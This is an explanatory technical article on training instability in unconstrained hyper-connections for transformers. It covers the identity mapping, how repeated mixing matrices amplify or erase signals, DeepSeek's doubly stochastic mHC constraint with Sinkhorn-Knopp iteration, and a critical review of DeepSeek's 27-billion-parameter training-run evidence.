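# Training instability in unconstrained hyper-connections

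## Residual connections and hyper-connections

Hyper-connections are a way of connecting the layers of a deep neural network. Researchers at ByteDance proposed them in September 2024 as a replacement for the residual connection, the additive link that almost all large language models use. A residual connection gives a network one running record, to which every layer adds its output. Hyper-connections give it several such records, and the network learns how to blend them during training. The design lowers a model's error with almost no extra arithmetic, but at the end of 2025 DeepSeek reported that it can also make large models unstable to train. DeepSeek attributes this instability to the lack of an identity mapping, a property that ordinary residual connections have.

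### The residual stream and the identity mapping

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each one. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, revises these vectors in a long series of small steps called sublayers. An attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer processes each token's vector by itself. One of each makes up a transformer block. DeepSeek counts every sublayer as a layer in its plots, so a 30-block model appears as 60 layers deep. In a mixture-of-experts model, most feed-forward sublayers contain many parallel sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test model is of this type and uses about 4.1 billion parameters per token.

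A sublayer does not replace the vector x that it receives. It computes a correction F(x), and the network adds the two:

x′ = x + F(x)

The running vector is the residual stream. Applying the update again and again, from sublayer l up to a later sublayer L, gives

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

where each F has its own weights. The early vector x_l turns up in the later one multiplied by exactly 1, however many sublayers lie between. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, drew attention to this property in networks for image recognition. They showed that it works in reverse too. Training has to trace the model's error back from the output to the earliest layers, and by the chain rule the derivative of x_L with respect to x_l is 1 plus a term that runs through the sublayers. Because of that 1, the error signal at the top reaches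 the bottom directly, even when the weights in between are tiny.

Kaiming He and colleagues then deliberately broke the identity path. If each unit multiplies the old vector by some number λ before adding its correction, the early signal is multiplied by the product of all the λs, which grows exponentially with depth when they exceed 1 and shrinks exponentially when they are below 1. They tested this on a 110-layer classifier of small images that had a 6.61% error rate with ordinary shortcuts. The network failed to train properly when they halved the old vector at every unit, and its error rate was 12.35% when they halved the correction as well.

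In one variant, close to what ByteDance would later try, He and colleagues replaced the plain shortcut with a learned linear map. The error rose to 12.22%, although the same replacement had worked well in a 34-layer network. A learned map can represent the identity, so the network had lost no expressive power. Its training error also rose, and they concluded that the problem was in optimisation, meaning that training did not reach a better solution that the network could represent.

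### What engineers watch during training

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token of a text, as the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models did for the six open models of *K2-Horizon* (2026). The training loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. The differences in loss that matter in work on hyper-connections are small, usually around 0.02.

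Each training step computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient norm is the gradient's length as a vector, which measures its overall size. Engineers plot it because a sudden jump often accompanies problems in the loss. In *K2-V2* (2025), a paper on an earlier model from the K2 Team, spikes in the gradient norm occurred in much the same stretches of training as spikes in the loss.

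A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a 300-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps and barely matter, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores to nearly the level of random guessing. A run that never recovers has diverged. Even recoverable spikes can disrupt training. *ZClip* (2025) cites a 540-billion-parameter run with more than 20 spikes, each of which forced the engineers to return to a saved checkpoint and skip several hundred batches of data.

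The standard defence is gradient clipping. When the gradient norm exceeds a threshold, often 1.0, clipping scales the whole gradient down to that norm without changing its direction. This limits the damage from one bad step but does not remove the cause. *AdaGC* (2025) documents that a single threshold for the whole network can also miss an abnormal gradient confined to one part of it. The loss can therefore still spike in a run that uses clipping.

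### Why ByteDance changed the residual connection

Deep transformers also need normalisation, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, and where it sits decides whether the identity mapping survives. The original transformer normalised after the addition:

x′ = Norm(x + F(x))

This arrangement, Post-Norm, rescales the entire stream at every sublayer, including early signals. *SpanNorm* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on the gradient under the simplifying assumption that every normalisation divides it by the same factor σ. Each block contains two normalisations, so L blocks divide the gradient by σ to the power 2L. If σ is 1.05, 128 blocks shrink the gradient more than 250,000-fold. Wang and colleagues tried to train a Post-Norm model with 5 billion parameters, but it failed.

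Pre-Norm moves the normalisation inside the correction:

x′ = x + F(Norm(x))

Pre-Norm passes the residual stream along without normalizing it, and has become the standard choice for large language models. However, each sublayer adds an output of roughly constant size to a stream whose variance grows in proportion to the number of layers already passed, so the relative effect of a new layer falls as one over the square root of its depth. In a very deep network, late layers therefore contribute very little, and the vectors at neighbouring depths become nearly alike, which researchers call representation collapse.

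ByteDance proposed hyper-connections in response to this trade-off. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2025) describes vanishing gradients and representation collapse as two ends of a seesaw, where reducing one worsens the other. This is somewhat too simple, since the literature reviewed in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) finds that deep Post-Norm models suffer both from vanishing gradients and from a different kind of collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens grow alike. Still, the seesaw explains the design. Pre-Norm and Post-Norm each fix in advance how strongly the old stream and the new output count, and the ByteDance team wanted the network to learn those strengths.

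Learning the connection weights did not help with a single stream. In the team's tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, validation loss (the loss on text held out of training) was 2.811 with ordinary residual connections and 2.819 with learned weights on one stream. Changing the weight of a single stream scales the contributions of all earlier layers together, so the network cannot preserve one early layer's output while reducing another's. Two streams lowered the loss to 2.802 and four to 2.781. Eight lowered it only to 2.778, and four has remained the usual number.

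### How hyper-connections work

With n parallel streams, each token has n vectors of width C where it used to have one. Stacked as rows, they form an n-by-C matrix, which takes over the name x. In the notation that DeepSeek later used, the update at each sublayer is

x′ = H_res x + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x)

The raised T turns a row into a column. Three small mappings surround an otherwise unchanged sublayer:

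| Mapping | Shape | Job | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read gate, H_pre | 1 × n | Combines the streams into the one vector that the sublayer takes as input | 1 for one stream, 0 for the rest |
| Write gate, H_post | 1 × n | Sets how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives | 1 for every stream |
| Mixing matrix, H_res | n × n | Recombines the streams with one another | The identity matrix |

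The sublayer F still takes in one vector of width C and returns one, so attention or feed-forward, by far the largest part of the computation, runs once per sublayer rather than n times. This keeps the extra arithmetic small.

Each mapping is the sum of a fixed part and a part that depends on the token:

H = b + α · tanh(W x̃ᵀ)

b holds learned static values, the same for every token. x̃ is the normalised streams, and W is a learned projection with one row for each gate and n rows for the mixing matrix. tanh maps its input to between −1 and 1, and α is a learned scale. The second term lets a sublayer read, write and mix differently for each token. ByteDance also tested a static version that keeps only b. With four streams, this version has 24 numbers per sublayer, four for each gate and sixteen for the mixing matrix.

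The tanh bounds only the projection. Training can push b and α to any size, so entries of the mixing matrix may be negative or larger than 1, and its rows and columns may sum to anything. The original hyper-connections are unconstrained in this sense. For example, a mixing matrix for two streams might have rows (1.0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9), where each row gives the weights of the old streams in one new stream. Both rows sum to 1.1, so if the two streams held the same vector, each would come out 10% larger before the sublayer added anything.

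At the start of training, a network with hyper-connections computes the same function as a Pre-Norm transformer. The projection W begins at zero, which removes the token-dependent term, and α begins at 0.01, which keeps that term small when W first starts to change. The network makes n identical copies of each token's initial vector. The mixing matrix starts as the identity, so it leaves the copies unchanged. The read gate selects one copy, and it doesn't matter which because they are all equal. The write gate then adds the sublayer's full output to every copy, so each stream becomes x + F(x) and the streams remain equal after every sublayer. After the last sublayer, the network sums the streams and normalises the result, which cancels the factor of n.

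Which copy a sublayer reads does matter once training begins. The read gates take the streams in rotation, so each sublayer starts with a different stream from the one before it. Because different sublayers depend on different copies, the copies receive different gradients and grow different. From then on, nothing in the design keeps the mixing matrices at the identity.

Developers wanted hyper-connections because they lower the loss while adding little arithmetic. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the residual connection in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model cut the loss from 1.678 to 1.660 and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 52.4 to 55.8. ByteDance put the added arithmetic in its 7-billion-parameter model at about 0.15%. But moving n streams in and out of memory at every sublayer also takes time. Zhang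 and colleagues found that even an efficient implementation of DeepSeek's later version of the design lengthened training by 7% to 27%, while adding less than 1% to the arithmetic. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that one offshoot, Frac-Connections, breaks streams into chunks to reduce this memory traffic.

### The question DeepSeek took up

ByteDance's paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. On 31 December of that year, DeepSeek posted *mHC* (manifold-constrained hyper-connections), which the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists as a poster. DeepSeek wanted to explain why the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections had surged partway through training, even though ByteDance had reported unusually smooth runs with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

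The DeepSeek researchers attributed the instability to the loss of the identity mapping. In an ordinary residual network, an early signal reaches a later sublayer multiplied by 1, whereas with hyper-connections it is multiplied by the product of all the mixing matrices along the way, which has no fixed magnitude. Their remedy keeps the parallel streams and learned gates but makes each mixing matrix approximately doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1.

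## Why repeated mixing can amplify or erase a signal

DeepSeek's explanation is that the effects of the mixing matrices compound. A single matrix may change the streams by only a few percent, but a signal that enters near the bottom of the network passes through every matrix above it.

### The composite mapping

Write H_l for the mixing matrix at sublayer l, and u_l for what that sublayer adds to the streams, which is its output after the write gate has spread it. The update becomes

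x_{l+1} = H_l x_l + u_l

The next sublayer mixes everything it receives, so its matrix acts on u_l as well as on the older signal:

x_{l+2} = H_{l+1} H_l x_l + H_{l+1} u_l + u_{l+1}

Repeating the substitution up to a later sublayer L gives the equation on which *mHC* builds its case:

x_L = P_{l→L} x_l + P_{l+1→L} u_l + … + P_{L−1→L} u_{L−2} + u_{L−1}

where P_{l→L} = H_{L−1} ⋯ H_{l+1} H_l

The product P_{l→L} is the composite mapping from l to L. It is an n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of old stream j in stream i at the later depth. In an ordinary residual network every H is the number 1, so P is also 1 and the equation reduces to a plain sum. With hyper-connections, P depends on the H matrices being multiplied. The outputs of the sublayers in between have their own composite mappings, so mixing rescales those outputs too.

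Zhu and colleagues had already written out this product in an appendix to the original paper and used it to chart how strongly each sublayer's output feeds the later ones. Training could set the signs of the weights as well as their sizes, and in a trained 1-billion-parameter model, long-range connections often came in pairs, with a positive weight in one stream and a negative weight in another. These could cancel when the network summed its streams at the end.

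The error signal travels the same route downwards. If old stream j enters new stream i with weight H_ij, a small change in stream j changes stream i by H_ij times as much. The gradient at stream j therefore collects H_ij times the gradient at stream i, summed over all the new streams. This sum runs down a column of H, whereas the forward pass runs along a row. Writing g for the gradient, the part that travels along the residual streams is

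g_l = (P_{l→L})ᵀ g_L

The row sums of P thus indicate how much the mapping enlarges signals in the forward pass, and the column sums indicate how much it enlarges gradients in the backward pass. The equation omits gradients that pass through the sublayers or through the calculation of the mixing matrices, whose entries depend on the token.

### Two streams and sixty sublayers

Suppose a network has two streams and every sublayer has the same mixing matrix, with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). Each stream keeps its own content and takes in a tenth of the other's. If the streams hold a and b, they become a + 0.1b and 0.1a + b. Their sum is now 1.1 times the old sum, and their difference is 0.9 times the old difference. Sixty repetitions give

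sum: 1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304

difference: 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0018

If the first stream starts at 1 and the second at 0, both end near 152 and differ by less than 0.002. The same matrix has amplified what the streams have in common and almost erased their difference. With −0.1 in place of 0.1, the difference grows 304-fold and the common part almost disappears.

Sixty is the real depth of DeepSeek's largest test model. The appendix of *mHC* lists 30 blocks for the 27-billion-parameter model, each with two sublayers. DeepSeek measured a peak gain of about 3,000 in this model. Spread evenly over 60 sublayers, that is a factor of 3,000^(1/60), or about 1.143, at each one. The same appendix gives 12 blocks for the 3-billion-parameter model and 18 for the 9-billion one, so it is easy to work out what a steady gain would do at each depth:

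| DeepSeek model | Sublayers | Total gain at 1.10 per sublayer | Total gain at 1.143 per sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 24 | 10 | 25 |
| 9 billion parameters | 36 | 31 | 122 |
| 27 billion parameters | 60 | 304 | about 3,000 |

These figures are hypothetical, but they show how mixing behavior that is harmless in a small model could become a serious problem in a deeper one. The factor of 1.143 is also only an average rate. Real mixing matrices differ between sublayers, and one can undo another's effect.

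### Why the original design sets no limit

The tanh in the original design bounds only the token-dependent part of each mapping, and training can freely enlarge the scale α and the static values b. The starting values limit the gain at first. With four streams, b at the identity and α at its initial 0.01, the absolute values in a row of the mixing matrix add up to at most 1.04, so the gain over 60 sublayers is at most 1.04⁶⁰, or about 10.5. A gain of 3,000 therefore requires the parameters to change, but only slightly. The row total would have to be about 1.143 in each sublayer, which is 0.143 more than the identity gives, or about 0.036 for each of the row's four entries.

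Zhu and colleagues exempted the static values from weight decay, the standard practice of pulling parameters slightly towards zero at every step. This was sensible, since decay would have weakened the streams by shrinking the diagonal entries of the identity. But it left no force to return the matrix to the identity once it had drifted. The tanh was also not essential to the smooth runs that ByteDance reported. When the team removed it from the four-stream 1-billion-parameter model, validation loss fell by 0.002.

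Zhang and colleagues calculate the weight with which one sublayer's output enters a later sublayer's input. This weight is the product of the earlier write gate, the composite mapping between the two sublayers, and the later read gate. DeepSeek's version keeps each read weight between 0 and 1 and each write weight between 0 and 2. If the mixing matrix is fixed at the identity, the result for n streams must lie between 0 and 2n, or between 0 and 8 for four streams, however far apart the sublayers are. With unconstrained mixing, the composite mapping is a product of unconstrained matrices, so the weight has no comparable limit.

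### The condition DeepSeek chose

Fixing every mixing matrix at the identity would have removed the problem, but the streams could then no longer exchange information directly. DeepSeek decided against it because its early tests suggested that this exchange mattered most. In those tests, full hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and learning the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of that.

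"mHC: Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections" uses doubly stochastic mixing matrices. Because no entry is negative and each row sums to 1, every new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so it cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Each column also sums to 1, so each old stream contributes a total weight of 1 to the new streams. This keeps the sum of the streams, and therefore their mean, the same.

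The two conditions together also prevent the streams' overall length from growing. Take one coordinate of the vectors and let x_j be its value in stream j. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so for each new stream i

(Σ_j H_ij x_j)² ≤ Σ_j H_ij x_j²

When we sum over all the new streams, each x_j² on the right has a total weight equal to its column sum, which is 1. The sum of squares after mixing is therefore at most what it was before. The transpose of a doubly stochastic matrix is also doubly stochastic, so the same limit holds for gradients during the backward pass. *cmHC* (2026), which proposes a modified form of DeepSeek's method, states this guarantee only for fixed mixing coefficients, so the guarantee does not cover gradients that pass through the calculation of the coefficients.

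Double stochasticity is useful in a deep network because multiplication preserves it. If A and B are doubly stochastic, AB has no negative entries because neither A nor B has any. Multiplying a column of ones by B returns the column of ones, because B's rows sum to 1, and multiplying by A then does the same. The rows of AB therefore sum to 1, and applying the same argument to a row of ones shows that its columns do too. By repetition, the composite mapping over any number of sublayers is doubly stochastic. With a single stream, the only doubly stochastic matrix is the number 1, which gives the ordinary residual connection.

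### Sinkhorn–Knopp iteration

A network's learned parameters do not automatically form such matrices. DeepSeek calculates n² unrestricted values for each token and converts them with a procedure that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp published in 1967. The procedure first takes the exponential of every value to make them all positive. It then alternately divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. Dividing the rows moves the column sums slightly away from 1, but this error shrinks with every round.

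For example, suppose the exponentials form a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). The columns sum to 5 and 2, and dividing by those sums gives rows (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5). These rows sum to 1.3 and 0.7, and dividing again completes the first round:

| After round | First row | Second row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.286, 0.714 | 0.901, 1.099 |
| 2 | 0.661, 0.339 | 0.328, 0.672 | 0.989, 1.011 |
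| 3 | 0.666, 0.334 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.999, 1.001 |
| Limit | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 |

DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, which is far more than enough here, but the iteration can be much slower when the result is close to the identity. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.001, 1) converges to one with about 0.99 on the diagonal, but after 20 rounds its column sums are still 1.7% away from 1. Trained matrices are often this close to the identity. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* reports that in a 28-block model trained with DeepSeek's method, the largest entry in a row was typically between 0.90 and 1.

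The same paper warns that such errors can accumulate over depth and undermine stability, but in DeepSeek's version the accumulation is bounded. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so every row sums to 1 apart from rounding. Products of non-negative matrices with this property also have it, so no entry of the composite mapping can exceed 1, and no column of a four-stream mapping can sum to more than 4. This also explains why DeepSeek found the forward gain on target, while the backward gain deviated and reached a maximum of about 1.6. An unfinished iteration leaves some error in the gradient path, but it cannot bring back a gain in the thousands.

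### What averaging erases

A doubly stochastic matrix cannot enlarge a signal, but it can shrink one. If its rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the sum of the two streams stays the same, but their difference shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each sublayer. About 11% of the difference remains after ten sublayers, and about 0.00015% after sixty. By then, streams that started at 1 and 0 are both very close to 0.5. Each stream still carries the early signal at half strength, but the network can no longer recover which stream it came from.

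DeepSeek's condition, that the mixing matrices be doubly stochastic, limits the gain to at most 1 but sets no minimum, so repeated mixing can erase the differences between streams. In *oHC*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the streams into their mean and their deviations from it, and proved that doubly stochastic mixing leaves the mean unchanged and can shrink the deviations but not amplify them. *cmHC* shows that if each matrix moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the one that averages all the streams equally, the differences between the rows of the composite mapping shrink at least exponentially with depth. A shift of 4% at each of 60 sublayers would leave at most 9% of the largest possible difference.

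How much repeated mixing erases the differences between streams in practice seems to depend heavily on the initial mixing matrices. In a trained model with 24 sublayers and 3.9 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues found that the composite mapping kept only 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the energy in these differences, measured as the sum of their squares. Every mixing matrix in that model started as the equal average, the most destructive matrix in the permitted set. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* describes the opposite outcome, in which matrices that started near the identity stayed there and barely mixed the streams.

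An experiment in *cmHC* suggests why the two accounts differ. It uses a variant of DeepSeek's method that builds each mixing matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. When the starting values favoured a permutation other than the identity, the average matrix was still close to that permutation after 10,000 steps, so training had mostly preserved the starting point, whether good or bad.

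The streams do not become identical even when the composite mapping erases old differences, because each sublayer writes new ones through its write gate. Guo and colleagues report an average cosine similarity between streams of 0.81 in their doubly stochastic model and 0.66 when they fixed the mixing matrix at the identity (1 would mean that all streams point in the same direction). DeepSeek's condition therefore preserves the early signal but loses older distinctions between streams.

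### How far the argument reaches

Unconstrained mixing can provably make a signal explode, but this doesn't mean that training will lead to an explosion. At the first step every mixing matrix is the identity, so the composite mapping is too, and any amplification has to be learned. *mHC* calls it inevitable that the composite mapping will then move away from the identity. This is a reasonable expectation, but the mapping can move away from the identity without changing a signal's size. A rotation, for example, mixes the streams without stretching or shrinking them in any direction, and Guo and colleagues trained a model whose mixing matrices were all rotations. In theory, the danger comes from a gain that keeps pointing the same way from one sublayer to the next.

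Depth alone does not create such a gain. Zhu and colleagues saw no loss spikes when they trained their 7-billion-parameter dense model. Its parameter counts imply 32 blocks, or 64 sublayers, slightly more than in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues trained their 15-billion-parameter model with unconstrained mixing and fixed gates, and it reached the same loss as with full hyper-connections. The largest weights between its sublayers were higher than in a comparison model with learned gates and identity mixing, as the theory predicts. But Zhang and colleagues caution that these weights alone do not establish that training is unstable, and this model trained well.

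A large stream is not in itself a sign of failure. Each sublayer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so multiplying all the streams by 304 hardly changes what the sublayer computes. Ordinary residual streams also grow with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that in standard models they can become up to 120 times larger than in a design that removes this growth.

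The backward pass is more sensitive to size. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the derivative of a normalisation step contains a factor of one over the size of its input, so a larger stream passes back a smaller gradient. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) measures this effect in transformers and finds that the gradient shrinks more as it passes back through the normalisation when the activations are larger.

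In the two-stream example, the common part of the streams is 304 times larger when it reaches the top, and the final normalisation shrinks the returning gradient by about the same factor. The transposed composite mapping then enlarges this gradient 304-fold on the way down. The two effects roughly cancel, so the earliest sublayers receive a gradient of ordinary size. The late sublayers add outputs of normal size to a stream that is already hundreds of times larger, so they have little influence on the result and receive little gradient. If every signal grew at the same steady rate, the likely symptom would be late sublayers that hardly learn, rather than a sudden jump in the gradient norm.

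Gradients can explode only if the amplification is uneven. The example matrix, with −0.1 off the diagonal, amplifies differences between the streams. If the streams are nearly identical, the forward pass has almost no difference to amplify, so the streams stay at a modest size and normalisation does not shrink the gradient. But a gradient that differs between the streams, such as one from a sublayer that reads only the first, still grows by 10% at every step of the backward pass.

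The gain can also differ between tokens, because each token has its own mixing matrices. A sublayer can learn to produce larger outputs as the stream grows, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that the sublayer can match the stream's size only on average across tokens. Its output would be too small relative to the stream for tokens with unusually high gain, and too large for tokens with unusually low gain.

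## DeepSeek's 27B training runs

Unconstrained mixing can in theory amplify a signal without limit, but training doesn't necessarily cause this. DeepSeek's first evidence of instability in practice comes from a 27-billion-parameter language model that it trained in three versions. The baseline has ordinary residual connections. The other two have four streams each, one with hyper-connections (HC) and one with DeepSeek's manifold-constrained version (mHC).

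### The shared set-up

The architecture follows DeepSeek-V3, the company's mixture-of-experts model from December 2024. Each stream holds 2,560 numbers per token, so four streams hold 10,240. The first of the 30 transformer blocks has an ordinary feed-forward sublayer. In the others, every token passes through the same two sub-networks, plus six that the model selects for it from a pool of 72.

| Setting | 27-billion-parameter model |
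|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 4.14 billion |
| Depth | 30 blocks, or 60 sublayers |
| Training text | 262 billion tokens |
| Training steps | 50,000 |
| Batch | 1,280 sequences of 4,096 tokens |
| Optimiser | AdamW, with weight decay of 0.1 |
| Base learning rate | 0.0004 |
| Warm-up | 2,000 steps |
| Reductions in learning rate | To 31.6% of the base at step 40,000 and 10% at step 45,000 |

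At this batch size, a model trains on about 5.2 million tokens per step. Over the whole run, it trains on about 63 tokens for every parameter it uses per token, the same ratio DeepSeek used for its 3-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek lists one set of values for the 27-billion-parameter model, so the three versions should differ only in their connections.

### The surge at step 12,000

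The HC model's loss surged at about step 12,000, after the model had trained on roughly 63 billion tokens, a quarter of its training text. Its gradient norm was also unstable, and DeepSeek describes the two problems as highly correlated. The learning rate had been constant for 10,000 steps and stayed constant for another 28,000, so a change in the rate cannot have caused the surge.

DeepSeek plots the surge as HC's loss minus mHC's. This gap alone doesn't show which model changed, because it would also widen if mHC suddenly improved. Another plot compares both designs with the baseline and shows that HC is the one that departs from its earlier course.

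Plotting the gap between two models' losses makes small effects easier to see. Some batches of text are harder to predict than others, so any model's loss jitters from step to step. If two models read the same batches in the same order, subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the jitter. But a gap plot can also make a small change look dramatic. The whole advantage of mHC over the baseline was 0.021 at the end of training, and on a plot scaled to show this, a rise of one or two hundredths looks steep. The same rise would hardly show on an ordinary loss curve, which for these models starts near 11.8, the loss from guessing evenly among the 129,280 tokens in the vocabulary. DeepSeek does not give a figure for the height of the surge.

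The harm an unstable gradient does depends partly on the optimiser. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, then multiplies by the learning rate to get the update. If a parameter's gradients were always ten times larger, its updates would therefore be the same.

A sudden jump is different. With DeepSeek's settings, the newest gradient contributes 10% of the average gradient, and its square contributes 5% of the average square. If one gradient is far larger than all the recent ones, the parameter moves at that step by

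0.1 / √0.05 ≈ 0.45 learning rates

The parameter keeps moving in the same direction, by about 8% less at each step, because the jump fades slowly from the averages. In total, the single gradient shifts it by about 5.8 times the learning rate, and ordinary gradients have little effect on it until the averages return to normal. A burst of abnormal gradients can therefore push many parameters off course at once and delay their correction. Gradient clipping would reduce the damage, but DeepSeek's list of training settings does not mention it, so it is unclear whether the surge occurred despite clipping.

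The timing of the surge is harder to explain. The peak gain of about 3,000, if shared evenly among the sublayers, requires each entry of a mixing matrix to shift by only about 0.036. AdamW can move a parameter by roughly one learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.0004 it could produce that shift in about 90 steps if every step went in the same direction. The mixing matrices could have reached a dangerous gain soon after warm-up, but the surge came later. Either training did not push them steadily in that direction, or a high gain was not enough to cause a surge on its own. The loss curves are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

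### The HC model finished and beat the baseline

The mHC model ended training with a loss 0.021 below the baseline's, so it gave the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. Its gradient norm stayed stable throughout and was comparable to the baseline's. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, but mHC took longer. DeepSeek puts the extra time at 6.7%, in which the baseline could have trained on about 18 billion more tokens.

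DeepSeek does not state a final loss for HC, but it does give benchmark scores for all three models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Baseline | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
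| MATH | Competition mathematics | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

HC beat the baseline on all eight benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average. mHC gained 4.5 points, so HC achieved about four-fifths of the stable model's improvement despite its instability. A model ruined by training would score near chance, which is 25% on MMLU and HellaSwag (four answer choices per question) and 50% on PIQA (two choices).

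The differences between HC and mHC are mostly small. mHC scored higher on seven benchmarks, but its lead exceeded one point only on BBH, DROP and TriviaQA. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a 0.6-point lead there is about eight problems. Scores can also change considerably between neighbouring checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues dropped several benchmarks from their own averages because the results fluctuated by more than 20% from one checkpoint to the next. The table is good evidence that both multi-stream designs beat the baseline, but much weaker evidence that the surge did lasting damage.

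Some published accounts describe a very different outcome. Introl's *DeepSeek mHC*, an article from a company that installs AI hardware, claims that amplification destroyed the HC model in a "catastrophic divergence" and that its gradients became infinite. But DeepSeek's table includes benchmark scores for the HC model, which a destroyed model could not have produced. The article also misreports the baseline's scores, giving 82.1% on GSM8K and 79.4% on MMLU where DeepSeek reports 46.7% and 59.0%. The Decoder's *New Deepseek technique balances signal flow and learning capacity* gives the correct benchmark scores and the correct step for the surge, but still refers to "crashes" with HC.

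DeepSeek's own wording may have encouraged these accounts. *mHC* refers to "severe training instability" in its abstract and says in its conclusion that unconstrained connections lead to "signal divergence". The second phrase means that signals change in size as they pass through the network, not that the training run diverged.

The HC model had a good chance to recover from the surge because 38,000 steps, or about 199 billion tokens, remained. The last 10,000 steps also used much lower learning rates, which usually stabilize a noisy run. A surge near the end of training could have done more harm.

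### What else mHC changes

DeepSeek attributes the difference in stability to the constraint on the mixing matrix. But mHC also computes and limits the read and write gates differently:

| Component | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing matrix | Any real numbers | Approximately doubly stochastic |
| Read gate | Any real numbers | Between 0 and 1 |
| Write gate | Any real numbers | Between 0 and 2 |
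| Function applied to the projection | tanh, before scaling by α and adding the static values | Sigmoid for the gates and Sinkhorn–Knopp for mixing, after scaling and adding |
| Input to the projection | Each stream separately | All four streams joined into one vector |

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DeepSeek uses it directly for the read gate and doubles its output for the write gate. DeepSeek applies the sigmoid last, so it bounds the whole gate, unlike the tanh in HC.

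Any of these changes could affect stability. For example, DeepSeek made the read gate's weights non-negative to prevent signals from cancelling, which can happen in HC when a sublayer reads one stream with a positive weight and a similar stream with a negative one. If two streams point in the same direction and have lengths of 1 and 0.99, weights of 1 and −1 leave a vector of length 0.01. The sublayer then normalises its input, which enlarges this vector a hundredfold and enlarges the gradient by the same factor in the backward pass. DeepSeek's normalisation includes a safeguard against division by zero, but at 10⁻²⁰ it is far too small to prevent this.

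Similar streams can cancel when a sublayer adds them together using read weights of opposite signs. This would make the gradient norm unstable even if every mixing matrix were the identity. The cancellation could start or stop suddenly as the streams become more similar or a weight changes sign. DeepSeek does not report whether it happened in the HC run. Non-negative read weights would make it much less likely.

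The write gate can also cause instability. In HC, a sublayer can learn to write its output to a stream with a weight of 5 or 50, which enlarges the stream even if the mixing matrix does not. In mHC, the weight cannot exceed 2. When the sigmoid's input is 0, the weight is 1, the starting value ByteDance used.

HC and mHC also compute their token-dependent coefficients from different information. HC normalises each stream separately and applies the same projection weights to all of them, so the term that governs how one stream feeds into the others depends on that stream alone. Normalisation also removes the stream's size, so HC cannot adjust the mixing when one stream grows ten times larger than the rest. mHC joins the four streams before normalising them, which preserves their relative sizes, and gives every coefficient its own weights for all 10,240 numbers in the joined streams. Its projections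 have about 246,000 weights per sublayer, 16 times as many as HC's. Over 60 sublayers, they add up to about 15 million parameters, a tiny share of the model's 27 billion, but mHC has much more information to correct an imbalance between streams.

These other changes measurably affect quality. Zhang and colleagues fixed the mixing matrix at the identity in two 15-billion-parameter models, so neither model mixed its streams. The loss was 1.664 in the model with HC's gates and 1.660 in the one with mHC's.

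DeepSeek would have needed a fourth run, with mHC's gates and an unconstrained mixing matrix, to isolate the effect of the constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of this design with 15 billion parameters, and it averaged 56.2 on their benchmarks against 55.0 for full mHC. Their result measures quality in a smaller model, so it doesn't show whether a 27-billion-parameter version would have had a surge. The reverse test would keep HC's original gates but make the mixing matrix doubly stochastic. If that model trained smoothly at 27 billion parameters, DeepSeek's explanation would be much stronger.

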